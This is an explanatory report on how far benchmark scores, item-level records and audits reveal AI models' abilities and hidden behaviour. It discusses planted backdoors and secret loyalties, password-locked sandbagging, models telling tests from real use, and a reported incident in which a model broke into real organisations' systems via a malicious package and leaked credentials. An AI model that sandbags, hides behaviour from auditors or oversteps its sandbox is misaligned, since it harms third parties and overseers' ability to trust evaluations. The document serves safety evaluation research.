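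The prediction is still useful when a capability is unreported but typical of similar models. If nearly every model with similar scores does well on CyberGym, this one probably does too, even if its developer never mentions hacking. An outsider could reasonably use such an estimate to ask for a test or to take precautions. A low predicted score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because it means only that similar models lacked the ability, and the developer may have trained this one for it specifically.

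This argument holds even though two factors explain a high share of the variation, because a single unusual ability, which may be what a safety auditor cares about most, adds almost nothing to the total. In a complete standardised table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, a score three standard deviations above its prediction would account for 9 of 11,172 units of variation, or 0.08%. If two factors explained 95% of the variation, the other 5% could contain about 60 such scores.

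Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model whose pattern of abilities doesn't closely resemble any other in the table, and propose adding information about the model's training data and design. That would help if the developer disclosed what made the model unusual, but not if the cause was a secret training set. BenchPress's median percentage error already varies about 40-fold between models. Models stronger than any in the predictor's training data are also hard to predict, a problem shared by methods that predict results on single items.

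If an unusual score is published, the prediction error becomes visible and can be a warning sign that the score needs examining. BenchPress cannot predict behaviour that nobody has tested in any model, because it has no column for that behaviour.

### Benchmarks that fit the main factor worst

If all 133 benchmarks reflected general ability equally, each would have a weight of 0.087 on the first factor. The lowest actual weight is 0.042. The five benchmarks with the lowest weights are OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents), FACTS Grounding (keeping answers to a supplied text), a safety suite from the OLMES collection, MathArena Apex (hard mathematics), and MRCR v1 (finding information in long inputs). Safety and factual grounding are therefore among the qualities that a model's overall strength predicts least, though a mathematics test is also among the five.

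The safety suite is also an outlier in pairwise comparisons. For each benchmark, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found the other benchmark whose scores correlated most closely with its own. The median of these correlations was 0.97. The safety suite's was 0.62, the lowest of all 132 benchmarks with enough data, and its closest match was HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. At that correlation, HumanEval scores account for only about 38% of the variation in the safety suite's scores, after both are transformed.

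The 0.97 figure is inflated because some pairs of benchmarks share only five models. If a benchmark were compared with 100 unrelated ones on five models each, the strongest correlation would be at least 0.97, positive or negative, almost half the time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn about this with the example of two unrelated benchmarks, one of professional work and one of web search, that correlate at 0.99 across five strong models. The safety suite's low figure may also be partly due to sparse data, since a benchmark needs only eight models to be included in the matrix.

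Even so, the matrix is little help in predicting how safely a model behaves. The OLMES suite is the only one of the 133 benchmarks labelled as a safety test, and the estimate from its best neighbour is typically off by 5.8 points. An error of that size in a mathematics score might not change a customer's choice, but on a safety test it could be the difference between 1% and 7% of answers being unsafe.

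## Predicting results on single items

To guess which items a model failed, a reader needs other models' results on each item, not just the overall scores that BenchPress uses. If nearly all the models in Stanford's record for Humanity's Last Exam failed a question, a new model with an average score probably failed it too. Such guesses can be much better than chance, but most of their accuracy comes from knowing which items are hard for every model. It is difficult to show that any of it comes from information about the new model in particular.

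### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for scoring human exams, gives each model a latent ability θ and each item a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the chance that the model passes the item is

σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance of passing an item with b = 0, a 50% chance with b = 2 and a 12% chance with b = 4.

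A reader can estimate the difficulties by fitting this formula to other models' records, and then use the new model's published score to find that model's θ. The expected score is the average of σ(θ − b) over all the items. It always rises with θ, so each score between 0% and 100% fits only one value of θ. Suppose a test has 300 items, 100 at each of the three difficulties above. A score of 50% means θ = 2, because 88%, 50% and 12% average to 50%. A score of 70% means θ is about 3.34, which raises the three chances to 97%, 79% and 34%.

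Seeing the model's result on each item would not improve this estimate of θ. In the simplest form of IRT, the best-fitting θ is the one that makes the expected number of passes equal the actual number, regardless of which items the model passed.

A predicted 50% chance of success on an item describes the reader's uncertainty and doesn't mean the model would pass half the time if it tried the item repeatedly. A model as consistent as Claude Opus 5 was on business tasks may fail that item every time.

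### The same ranking for every model

Raising θ increases the chance of passing each item but never changes the order of the items. Under the formula, the same items are therefore the most likely failures for every model, and the reader uses the published score only to decide how many items to mark as failed. If a model failed 150 of the 300 items, the reader marks the 150 hardest.

A simpler method is to count how many other models failed each item and predict failure on those with the highest counts. If every model in the record tried every item, ranking the items by fitted difficulty gives the same order as ranking them by count. Simple IRT then predicts the same failures as counting does and adds only a probability for each. It can improve the order when the record has gaps, as Stanford's does, because an item that three of five strong models failed is probably harder than one that three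 of five weak models failed.

On the invented test, the reader would mark all 100 of the hardest items and 50 of the middle ones as failures. On average, 88 of the hardest and 25 of the middle ones would be real failures. The reader would find 113 of the 150 failures, or 75%, compared with 50% from marking 150 items at random. All the improvement comes from knowing the items' difficulty.

More elaborate versions of IRT describe each item in more detail. In Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the chance of success is

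c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)).

Here a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. The floor c allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. On a four-option question with c = 0.25, d = 1 and a = 1, a model two units below the item's difficulty has a 34% chance of success, compared with 12% if c were 0. Items with different values of a can change order as θ rises, so a strong model and a weak one may get different lists. But two models with the same score still get the same list, even if one is much better at law and the other at chemistry.

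Subject scores can separate those two models, because a reader can estimate a different θ for each subject and then predict more failures in law for the model that is weak at law. This information is specific to the model and comes entirely from published averages. Within law, however, the reader is still ranking questions by how many other models failed them.

### Predictions from 35 abilities

In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) replaced the single ability with 35, such as working with polynomials or diagnosing errors. A language model tagged each question in three mathematics benchmarks with the abilities it requires, and experts checked a tenth of the tags. They then estimated the abilities of 41 models from their marks and used these estimates to predict the models' results on other questions.

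The researchers tested nine settings. In three, they learned the abilities from 90% of a benchmark's items and predicted results on the other 10%. In the other six, they learned from one benchmark and predicted results on another. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that an item the model passed gets a higher prediction than an item it failed. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark. Across benchmarks, it was 0.77 to 0.86 according to the abstract, but 0.77 to 0.81 according to the results section. In physics, chemistry and computer science, it was 0.77 to 0.79.

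A total score is not enough for the method, which uses the target model's marks on hundreds of items and ability tags for every item it predicts. A reader who had those marks would already know most of the model's failures on the benchmark.

The simpler methods used for comparison are also too weak. Predictions from overall accuracy and from IRT with one ability both had an AUC of exactly 0.5, the same as guessing, because the researchers gave every unseen item the same neutral difficulty, so these methods made the same prediction for every item. The researchers did not test the rule "most models fail this item". On the invented 300-item test, ranking items by difficulty alone gives an AUC of 0.84, so values in the 0.80s don't show that a method has learned anything specific to one model. The tags may partly stand in for difficulty, since a question that needs integral calculus and several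 steps is probably harder for most models than one that needs only arithmetic.

A better test would compare only items that the same number of other models had failed. The failure count would have an AUC of 0.5 on those items, so any higher AUC would have to come from other information, such as knowledge of the particular model.

### How often models share errors

Predicting from other models' records works only if models tend to fail the same items. Raw agreement exaggerates this tendency, because two strong models agree on most items simply by passing them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt use a measure that corrects for it:

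similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two models each score 80%. If their failures were unrelated, they would have the same result on 68% of items (64% both pass, 4% both fail). If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Both then fail 12% of the items, so when one fails, the other also fails 60% of the time, compared with 20% if their failures were unrelated. Items that are hard for all models would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show a special connection between the two.

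Models also often choose the same wrong answer. On a benchmark of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement between models when both were individually accurate, and when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The record of a model's predecessor or close relative, if one exists, therefore deserves extra weight. Shared errors also occur outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77.

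The errors that models share only partly show which questions the strongest models will get wrong. On the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. If a reader assumed that the best model failed every question the vote got wrong, at most 61% of those guesses could be correct, because the vote made 15.7 errors per 100 questions and the model only 9.5. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so all of them failed on only 1.6%.

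Failures on single items are also hard to predict when a new model is stronger than every model in the record. Suppose all the earlier models failed the same 60 items and the new one failed 20 of them. All 60 items have the same failure count, so the counts don't help identify which of about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of 20 the new model failed.

### From 50 known items to a whole score

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt studied a related problem, predicting a new model's score on a whole test from its results on a few items. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with item-level records for at least 84 models on each. Each method had access to a target model's results on up to 50 items. Some methods, including those based on IRT, also predict individual results, but the researchers graded only the predicted total score. The study therefore shows indirectly whether patterns in earlier models' results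 carry over to new models.

The simplest method estimates a model's whole score from its average on 50 random items. When the researchers split the models at random into known models and targets, this estimate was off by 4.8 points. Using the known models to fit a regression from the 50 marks to the whole score reduced the error to 2.9 points. Averaged over the benchmarks, the reduction was 37%. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets of 50 items raised the reduction only to 42%, so the choice of items mattered much less than the regression.

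The result reversed when the targets were stronger than the known models. The researchers fitted the methods on the weaker half of the models and tested them on the top 30%. The random average was off by 4.6 points, about the same as before, but the regression was off by 13.6 because the relationship between weak models' marks and their totals didn't hold for strong models. Using 200 items only reduced the regression's error to 11.1 points. The two IRT methods were off by 4.7 and 5.1 points, which was better than the regression but no better than the random average.

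One method kept a small advantage. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) fits a separate regression for each new model, predicting its mark on an item from the earlier models' marks on the same item. It then uses the predictions to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

estimate = average mark on known items + (share of items unseen) × (average prediction on unseen items − average prediction on known items).

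Suppose a model's results are known for 50 items on a 1,000-item test, and it passed 70% of them. If the predictions average 71% on those 50 items and 66% on the other 950, the 50 were probably easier than the rest. The estimate for the whole test becomes 70 − 0.95 × 5, or about 65%, where 0.95 is the share of items with unknown results and 5 is the gap between the two average predictions. If the predictions are poor, the correction tends to be small, and the estimate stays close to the ordinary average.

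AIPW reduced the error by 30% for similar models and by 13% for stronger ones. According to Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, the reduction in variance can be at most the squared correlation between predicted and actual marks, and slightly less on small tests. The results therefore imply correlations of at least roughly 0.7 for similar models and 0.5 for stronger ones. On the invented 300-item test, difficulty alone gives a correlation of 0.62, so even AIPW's success may come mainly from information about which items are hard.

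### Whether newer methods do better

Work from 2026 improves predictions for similar models, but only slightly for stronger ones. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) choose items whose marks are closely related to the total score but overlap little with one another. Their regression also accounts for pairs of items, because passing two particular items together may indicate more ability than the two passes would separately.

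| Average error in points | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| **Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 50 items** | | |
| Random average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| **Bowyer and colleagues, 10% of items** | | |
| Random average | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Regression on chosen items | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Bowyer and colleagues also tested their method on model families missing from the records. The error stayed at 1.5 points, so the method handled models from unfamiliar developers much better than models of unfamiliar strength. Their regression tends to underestimate the scores of the strongest models, which may pass every chosen item.

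Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, had more success with a simpler method called BestRand. It runs five earlier models on a pool of items, draws 128 random subsets from the pool, and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The target models are then tested only on that subset, and their average score on it is the estimate. When the five models were older than the target models, BestRand's error was 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for a single random subset. Averaged over three kinds of difference between the two groups of models (strength, family and age), the errors were 1.69 points for BestRand and 1.95 for a single random subset.

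BestRand works because models fail many of the same items, so a subset that is too easy for one model is usually too easy for the others. Ling and colleagues show that this shared error is proportional to √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M), where ρ is the average correlation between models' marks and M is the number of models. If ρ is 0.3, going from 10 models to 1,000 only reduces the square root from 0.61 to 0.55. Testing more models therefore can't eliminate the error, but choosing a subset of typical difficulty can remove part of it.

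BestRand applies the rule "most models fail this item" by balancing the subset's difficulty, without trying to learn anything about the target model. The methods that tried to learn more from past records did worse than random sampling in all five of the team's tests on unfamiliar models. The comparison may somewhat understate how well these methods can do, because they improve with more earlier models to learn from and the main experiments supplied only five. But the results agree with those of AIPW in that item difficulty carries over to new models fairly well, while more detailed patterns often do not.

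A reader who already knows a new model's total score avoids the regressions' worst mistake, which is getting that total wrong, but still has to work out which items the model failed. None of these studies measures how accurately this can be done from the total and other models' records. A researcher could easily test it by hiding one model's marks in an existing record, revealing only its total, and counting how many of its failures each method identifies.

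### What item-level records add

Publishing a model's item-level results makes it unnecessary to guess them and improves predictions for other models. HELM, a project that runs many models on the same collection of tasks, publishes individual responses. Every Eval Ever, a community datastore, collects item-level results from many sources. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 benchmarks and 165 models in the datastore, but only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have results. Most pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

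Helm and colleagues dealt with these gaps by comparing the text of models' responses to similar questions, so two models don't need to have answered the same ones. To predict scores missing from the table, they combined this method with a low-rank method like the one in BenchPress, which uses only whole scores. On 45 models from Every Eval Ever, the average error fell from 9.6 points to 6.9. On HELM it fell from 13.9 to 12.0 with 10 models, but with all 93 the improvement was small enough to be chance. Individual responses therefore contain useful information that whole scores leave out, especially when there are few scores to learn from.

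Item-level records can also expose mistakes in the test. Stronger models are normally more likely to match the answer key, so if they are less likely to match it on some item, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel looked for this pattern in 114 models' results on about 21,000 items. For each item, they fitted a curve relating a model's ability to its chance of matching the key, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, and flagged the items that the zero ceiling fitted better. GPT-5.4, after weighing several strong models' judgments, labelled 95% of the 200 most suspicious items as having wrong keys. Anyone who ranks items by difficulty should remove such items, because better models are more likely to be marked wrong on them.

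In the same records, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which rates other models' answers, agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. An average score would have counted these agreements as correct answers.

### What releasing them costs

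The downside of publication depends on how much of the record a developer releases. A table of marks without the questions, like Stanford's, reveals little about the test. Land and Bikel's method needs only such a table, whereas Helm and colleagues' method needs the text of the questions and responses.

Pass-or-fail marks for each question can be enough to reveal a secret answer key if the questions are public. Anyone who can run the model can ask it a question it is recorded as passing, and its answer is probably correct. With records for several models, an outsider could recover most of the key without submitting anything to the test's organisers.

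Publishing full responses reveals more of the test, because a worked solution often repeats the question and ends with the answer. If developers later train models on these responses, the models' scores can rise without any improvement in ability. The organisers can replace the leaked questions, but new expert-written questions are expensive, and scores on them aren't directly comparable with the old scores.

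Responses to tests of dangerous abilities can be harmful to publish. A passing response in a hacking test may contain a working attack, and a correct answer in a biology test may contain dangerous instructions. For these tests, a developer could publish marks with broad category labels and show the full text only to vetted auditors.

Publishing marks alone is riskier when the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. If the requests are public, an attacker can see from the list of failures exactly which ones the model will carry out. An auditor needs the same list to check whether the failures are trivial or serious, so the developer could give it to auditors immediately and publish it only after fixing the failures or withdrawing the model.

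## Behaviour that averages cannot show

Even if a developer published the mark for every test item, readers might see no sign of a dangerous behaviour that appears on very few inputs. Auditors who can question a model, read its transcripts or retrain it can find behaviour that no average would show. In recent experiments, though, they often missed what they were looking for, and some flagged models that had no hidden behaviour.

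### How far an average can move

Suppose two models behave identically except on a fraction μ of inputs, and graders score every result between 0 and 1. The models' scores are equal wherever they behave alike and differ by at most 1 elsewhere, so their average scores over all inputs differ by at most μ. The same limit applies to accuracy, refusal rates and any other score on this scale.

Take a model that gives dangerous advice whenever a question contains some rare combination of words, which happens once in 100,000 questions. Its average over all questions is within 0.001 percentage points of the average for the same model without the flaw. On a test of 14,042 random questions, the size of MMLU, the chance that the trigger appears at all is

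1 − 0.99999¹⁴⁰⁴² ≈ 13%.

If the dangerous advice appears once and the model loses a mark for it, the score falls by 0.007 points. Two runs of the same model on a test this long can differ by 100 times as much through chance. In the other 87% of cases the flaw changes none of the marks, so an outsider who recovered the whole correctness vector would learn nothing about it. A service that answers a million questions a day would still give the dangerous advice about ten times a day.

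Common behaviour can also be missing from the marks, because graders record only what they check. A model that flatters the user while solving an equation correctly still gets a 1 if the grader checks only the answer. The flattery appears in the transcript but cannot be recovered from the marks.

An average over a narrower set of inputs can reveal more. If all the triggers fall within a topic that makes up 1 in 1,000 questions, the dangerous advice appears on 1% of the questions about that topic, and a test of 300 such questions has a 95% chance of including at least one trigger. But the tester has to pick the right topic before knowing what the flaw is.

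### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often find no failures. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no failures on n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures in n tries can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) apply the same arithmetic to a sample of 100,000 conversations, in which a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

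After 150 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 2%. After 14,042 tries, it could be 1 in 4,700. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tries without a failure, or about 21 tests the size of MMLU. Rounding weakens the evidence slightly, because a published failure rate of 0.0% on a test of more than 2,000 items could also mean one failure.

The rule also assumes that the test inputs are drawn at random from the inputs the model will meet in use. Running ten prompts 100 times each does not give 1,000 such draws. An attacker who knows a trigger will use it every time, however rare it is among ordinary questions. A model may also behave differently when an input looks like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from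 real use. It classified 5.4% of the transcripts from real use as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from each of six kinds of test. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 behaves better when tested. But if a model can tell tests from real use and acts on the difference, no number of tests without a failure can put an upper bound on its failure rate in use.

### An observer who sees only averages

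Cryptographers have defined what it means to hide something from a person who sees only averages. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. A backdoor in a classifier lets anyone with a secret key change its output by making a slight change to the input. Let h be a normally trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor. For a set Q of scoring rules, the backdoor is "statistic-access undetectable" if every rule q in Q satisfies

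|average of q(h(X), Y) − average of q(h̃(X), Y)| ≤ ε,

where X is a random input, Y is its correct label and ε is a small tolerance.

By the μ bound, a backdoor can easily meet this definition. If it changes the output on a share μ of inputs, and every rule gives a score from 0 to 1, the condition holds with ε = μ. The developer needs no cryptography, and more computing power wouldn't help the observer.

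Goldwasser and colleagues' main results concern observers with more access. They call a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish a model with the backdoor from one without it by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. They prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist. These signatures exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography depends on them. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, under more specific assumptions, that a developer can hide a backdoor in some simple kinds of model even from someone who has the full model and its training data.

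These theorems describe what a malicious developer could build, but they don't imply that all hidden behaviour is impossible to find. An auditor might guess the trigger if a model misbehaves whenever a user mentions a certain politician, and behaviour that arises by accident in training isn't protected by a secret key.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Three recent experiments measured how well auditors find behaviour that researchers have planted, but none tested auditors working from scores alone.

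For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and rarely admitted it when asked. The auditor, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

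In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team received the models and their test results and had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In Lamerton and Roger (2026), *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the planted behaviour was loyalty to a particular politician. The models, three sizes of Qwen-2.5, encouraged users towards extreme acts that would benefit this politician, but only if the user already held certain kinds of extreme views. They did so in about 70% of such conversations and otherwise acted as normal assistants. Auditors received five different amounts of information about what to look for.

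| What the auditors had | Experiment | Hidden behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | AuditBench | 35.5% of audits | Not measured |
| Chat and a tool that writes many varied prompts | AuditBench | 51.6–58.0% of audits | Not measured |
| Scores, transcripts, prompting and the models' internal activity | Sandbagging game, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 honest models |
| Permission to retrain the models | Sandbagging game, second phase | At least 1 of 2 models | At least 2 of 3 honest models |
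| Prompting, without knowing the politician | Secret loyalty | 0% of responses | 0% |
| Prompting, knowing the politician | Secret loyalty | 0–17% of responses, depending on model and technique | 0% |
| Automated conversations, knowing the politician and the trigger | Secret loyalty | 40–50% of conversations | Up to 70% |

Knowing what to look for helped auditors a great deal. In the secret-loyalty experiment, auditors who didn't know the politician found nothing in 3,150 responses from seven trained models, even though for a third of those responses they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When they knew the politician, asking about the loyalty revealed it in 10–17% of responses from the three main models. In AuditBench, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits by chat alone, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could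 also read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, it identified the deference in 41 audits but the concern for animal welfare in only 37, so a tool that exposes one behaviour can distract from another.

Access to a model's internals was of limited help. On one group of AuditBench models, tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On another group the rate stayed at about 34%, and a tool meant to push models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to recognise useful evidence from a tool or turn it into a correct guess. A more skilled auditor might do better. Lamerton and Roger note that in an earlier blind audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), tools that read a model's internals could recover a hidden objective that direct questioning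 never revealed.

The best AuditBench success rate, 58.0%, also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Half of the models learned them from invented documents describing the behaviour, and for these the best tool succeeded in about 85% of audits. The other half learned them from example conversations. If every model counts equally in the overall figure, the tool's success rate for this half was about 31%. In general, auditors also did worse on models trained to conceal their behaviour.

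A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, which gave it more chances to be right. In the secret-loyalty experiment, automated auditors that knew both the politician and the trigger got loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest model trained to be loyal. They got it in 70% of conversations with the version without that training, so an auditor relying on this test would have suspected the wrong model.

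Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each conversation was in random batches of 100 training conversations. This method found planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though the share of flags that were correct fell as planted examples became rarer. An outsider who has only a model's published scores can't run this check.

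### Hidden capability and retraining

Scores fail to reveal sandbagging for a different reason. The rules of the sandbagging game required each underperforming model to score at least 10 points higher on some test when given a password. The hidden difference was therefore large, but it didn't appear in the ordinary scores because ordinary test prompts don't include the password. A model that can't solve a problem and one that deliberately fails it receive the same mark. The correctness vector accurately describes how the model performed on the test, but it doesn't show what the model is capable of.

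The second team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase and classified only one of the five models correctly. It would have got three right by calling all five honest. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples of each test. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but classified only two of the five correctly.

The retraining was more useful than the final result suggests. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model to its full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The improved score may still be enough for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model is, whether the original failure came from sandbagging or from unfamiliarity with the format. Training on examples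 from tests where the model was not sandbagging didn't work, so an evaluator has to know which test to suspect.

Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging controlled by a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own. Their study also used only ten models, including five from a trial game, and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a general detection rate.

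### A case from real testing

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, which are security tests where a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and examined the first three more closely. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

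The alignment scores from before Mythos 5's release gave almost no sign of this. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model and released the second, which lacked some of the training meant to teach it to accept failure and respect boundaries. Its alignment scores were slightly worse than the first version's, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs, and the scores were comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

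The score on the exercise itself would not have helped. A capture-the-flag score records only whether the model found the flag. The Mythos 5 run timed out while the model was preparing another package, so in a table of results it would look like any other failed attempt. The text of earlier system cards was more informative than the numbers because it described milder reckless conduct, such as Mythos Preview searching a computer for users' credentials.

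Anthropic found the break-ins by searching transcripts. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. If Anthropic had published a break-in rate for those runs, it would have been about 0.004%, which rounds to 0.0% to one decimal place. The first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic later ran an automatic filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it selected. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

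The transcripts could still be misread. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers showed individual pieces of that evidence to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. An automated monitor made a similar mistake. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

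### Tests aimed at a known behaviour

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests around the conduct it had found. These also produce averages, but they put the model in situations where the behaviour is likely, so μ is no longer tiny. One test is a capture-the-flag task with no solution inside the permitted area. Another is a coding task that the model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. A third recreates parts of an incident involving OpenAI in which the model-sharing site Hugging Face was attacked.

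| Share of runs with the harmful act | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task with no permitted solution | 82% | 27% | 31% | 33% |
| Coding task that requires leaving the sandbox | 59% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Simplified Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An average can expose hidden behaviour if the tester already suspects it. In the first test, Mythos 5 stands out clearly from the other models, although its alignment scores before release had looked ordinary. The AuditBench researchers had a similar advantage when they checked their own models, because they knew which behaviour they had planted. They wrote 50 scenarios to bring it out, and every trained model showed it more strongly than the original Llama model did.

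The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5 did, but it was much less likely to cause serious harm in the capture-the-flag test. The Hugging Face test alone would have shown no difference between the four models. Before the incidents, Anthropic had no score for the situation that mattered, because it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated environment and had no permitted solution.

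These percentages are not estimates of how often the models would cause harm in use. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise outside a test. The models that acted harmfully in the capture-the-flag test also correctly treated their surroundings as at least partly fake.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a sample

Forecasting methods are designed to estimate how often a behaviour will occur even when the test is too small to show it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look at each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single response to it shows the behaviour. A larger sample of queries is more likely to include some with a much higher probability than the rest.

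Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability, p, grows with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by a roughly constant factor. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. In base 10, −log p has halved from 4 to 2. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 10% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 32% chance. The actual method fits this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

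The main tests of the method used requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. A tenfold error is large for a safety decision, but the method can warn of a problem when a test has found no failures.

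The forecast needs a probability for each query, which a published average doesn't supply. It also assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that the behaviour has at least a small probability on some ordinary queries. The secret loyalty did appear in 1.5–2.5% of conversations that resembled the trigger without meeting its condition. But Lamerton and Roger wrote those conversations knowing the trigger, and a random sample of ordinary questions might contain none like them.

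In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues address the difference between tests and real use by replaying past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rates as forecasts, which they compare with the rates they observe after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into an estimate of 15 or about 7.

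The method is best at detecting large changes. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of banned content changed by at least half between models, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, which Williams and colleagues think engineers can reduce.

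OpenAI estimates that the method can detect behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. The invented flaw that appears once in 100,000 questions would turn up about three times in 300,000 replayed conversations, if the grader recognised it. A failure that occurs once in ten million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million conversations, so OpenAI still recommends targeted tests and deliberate attempts to make the model fail.

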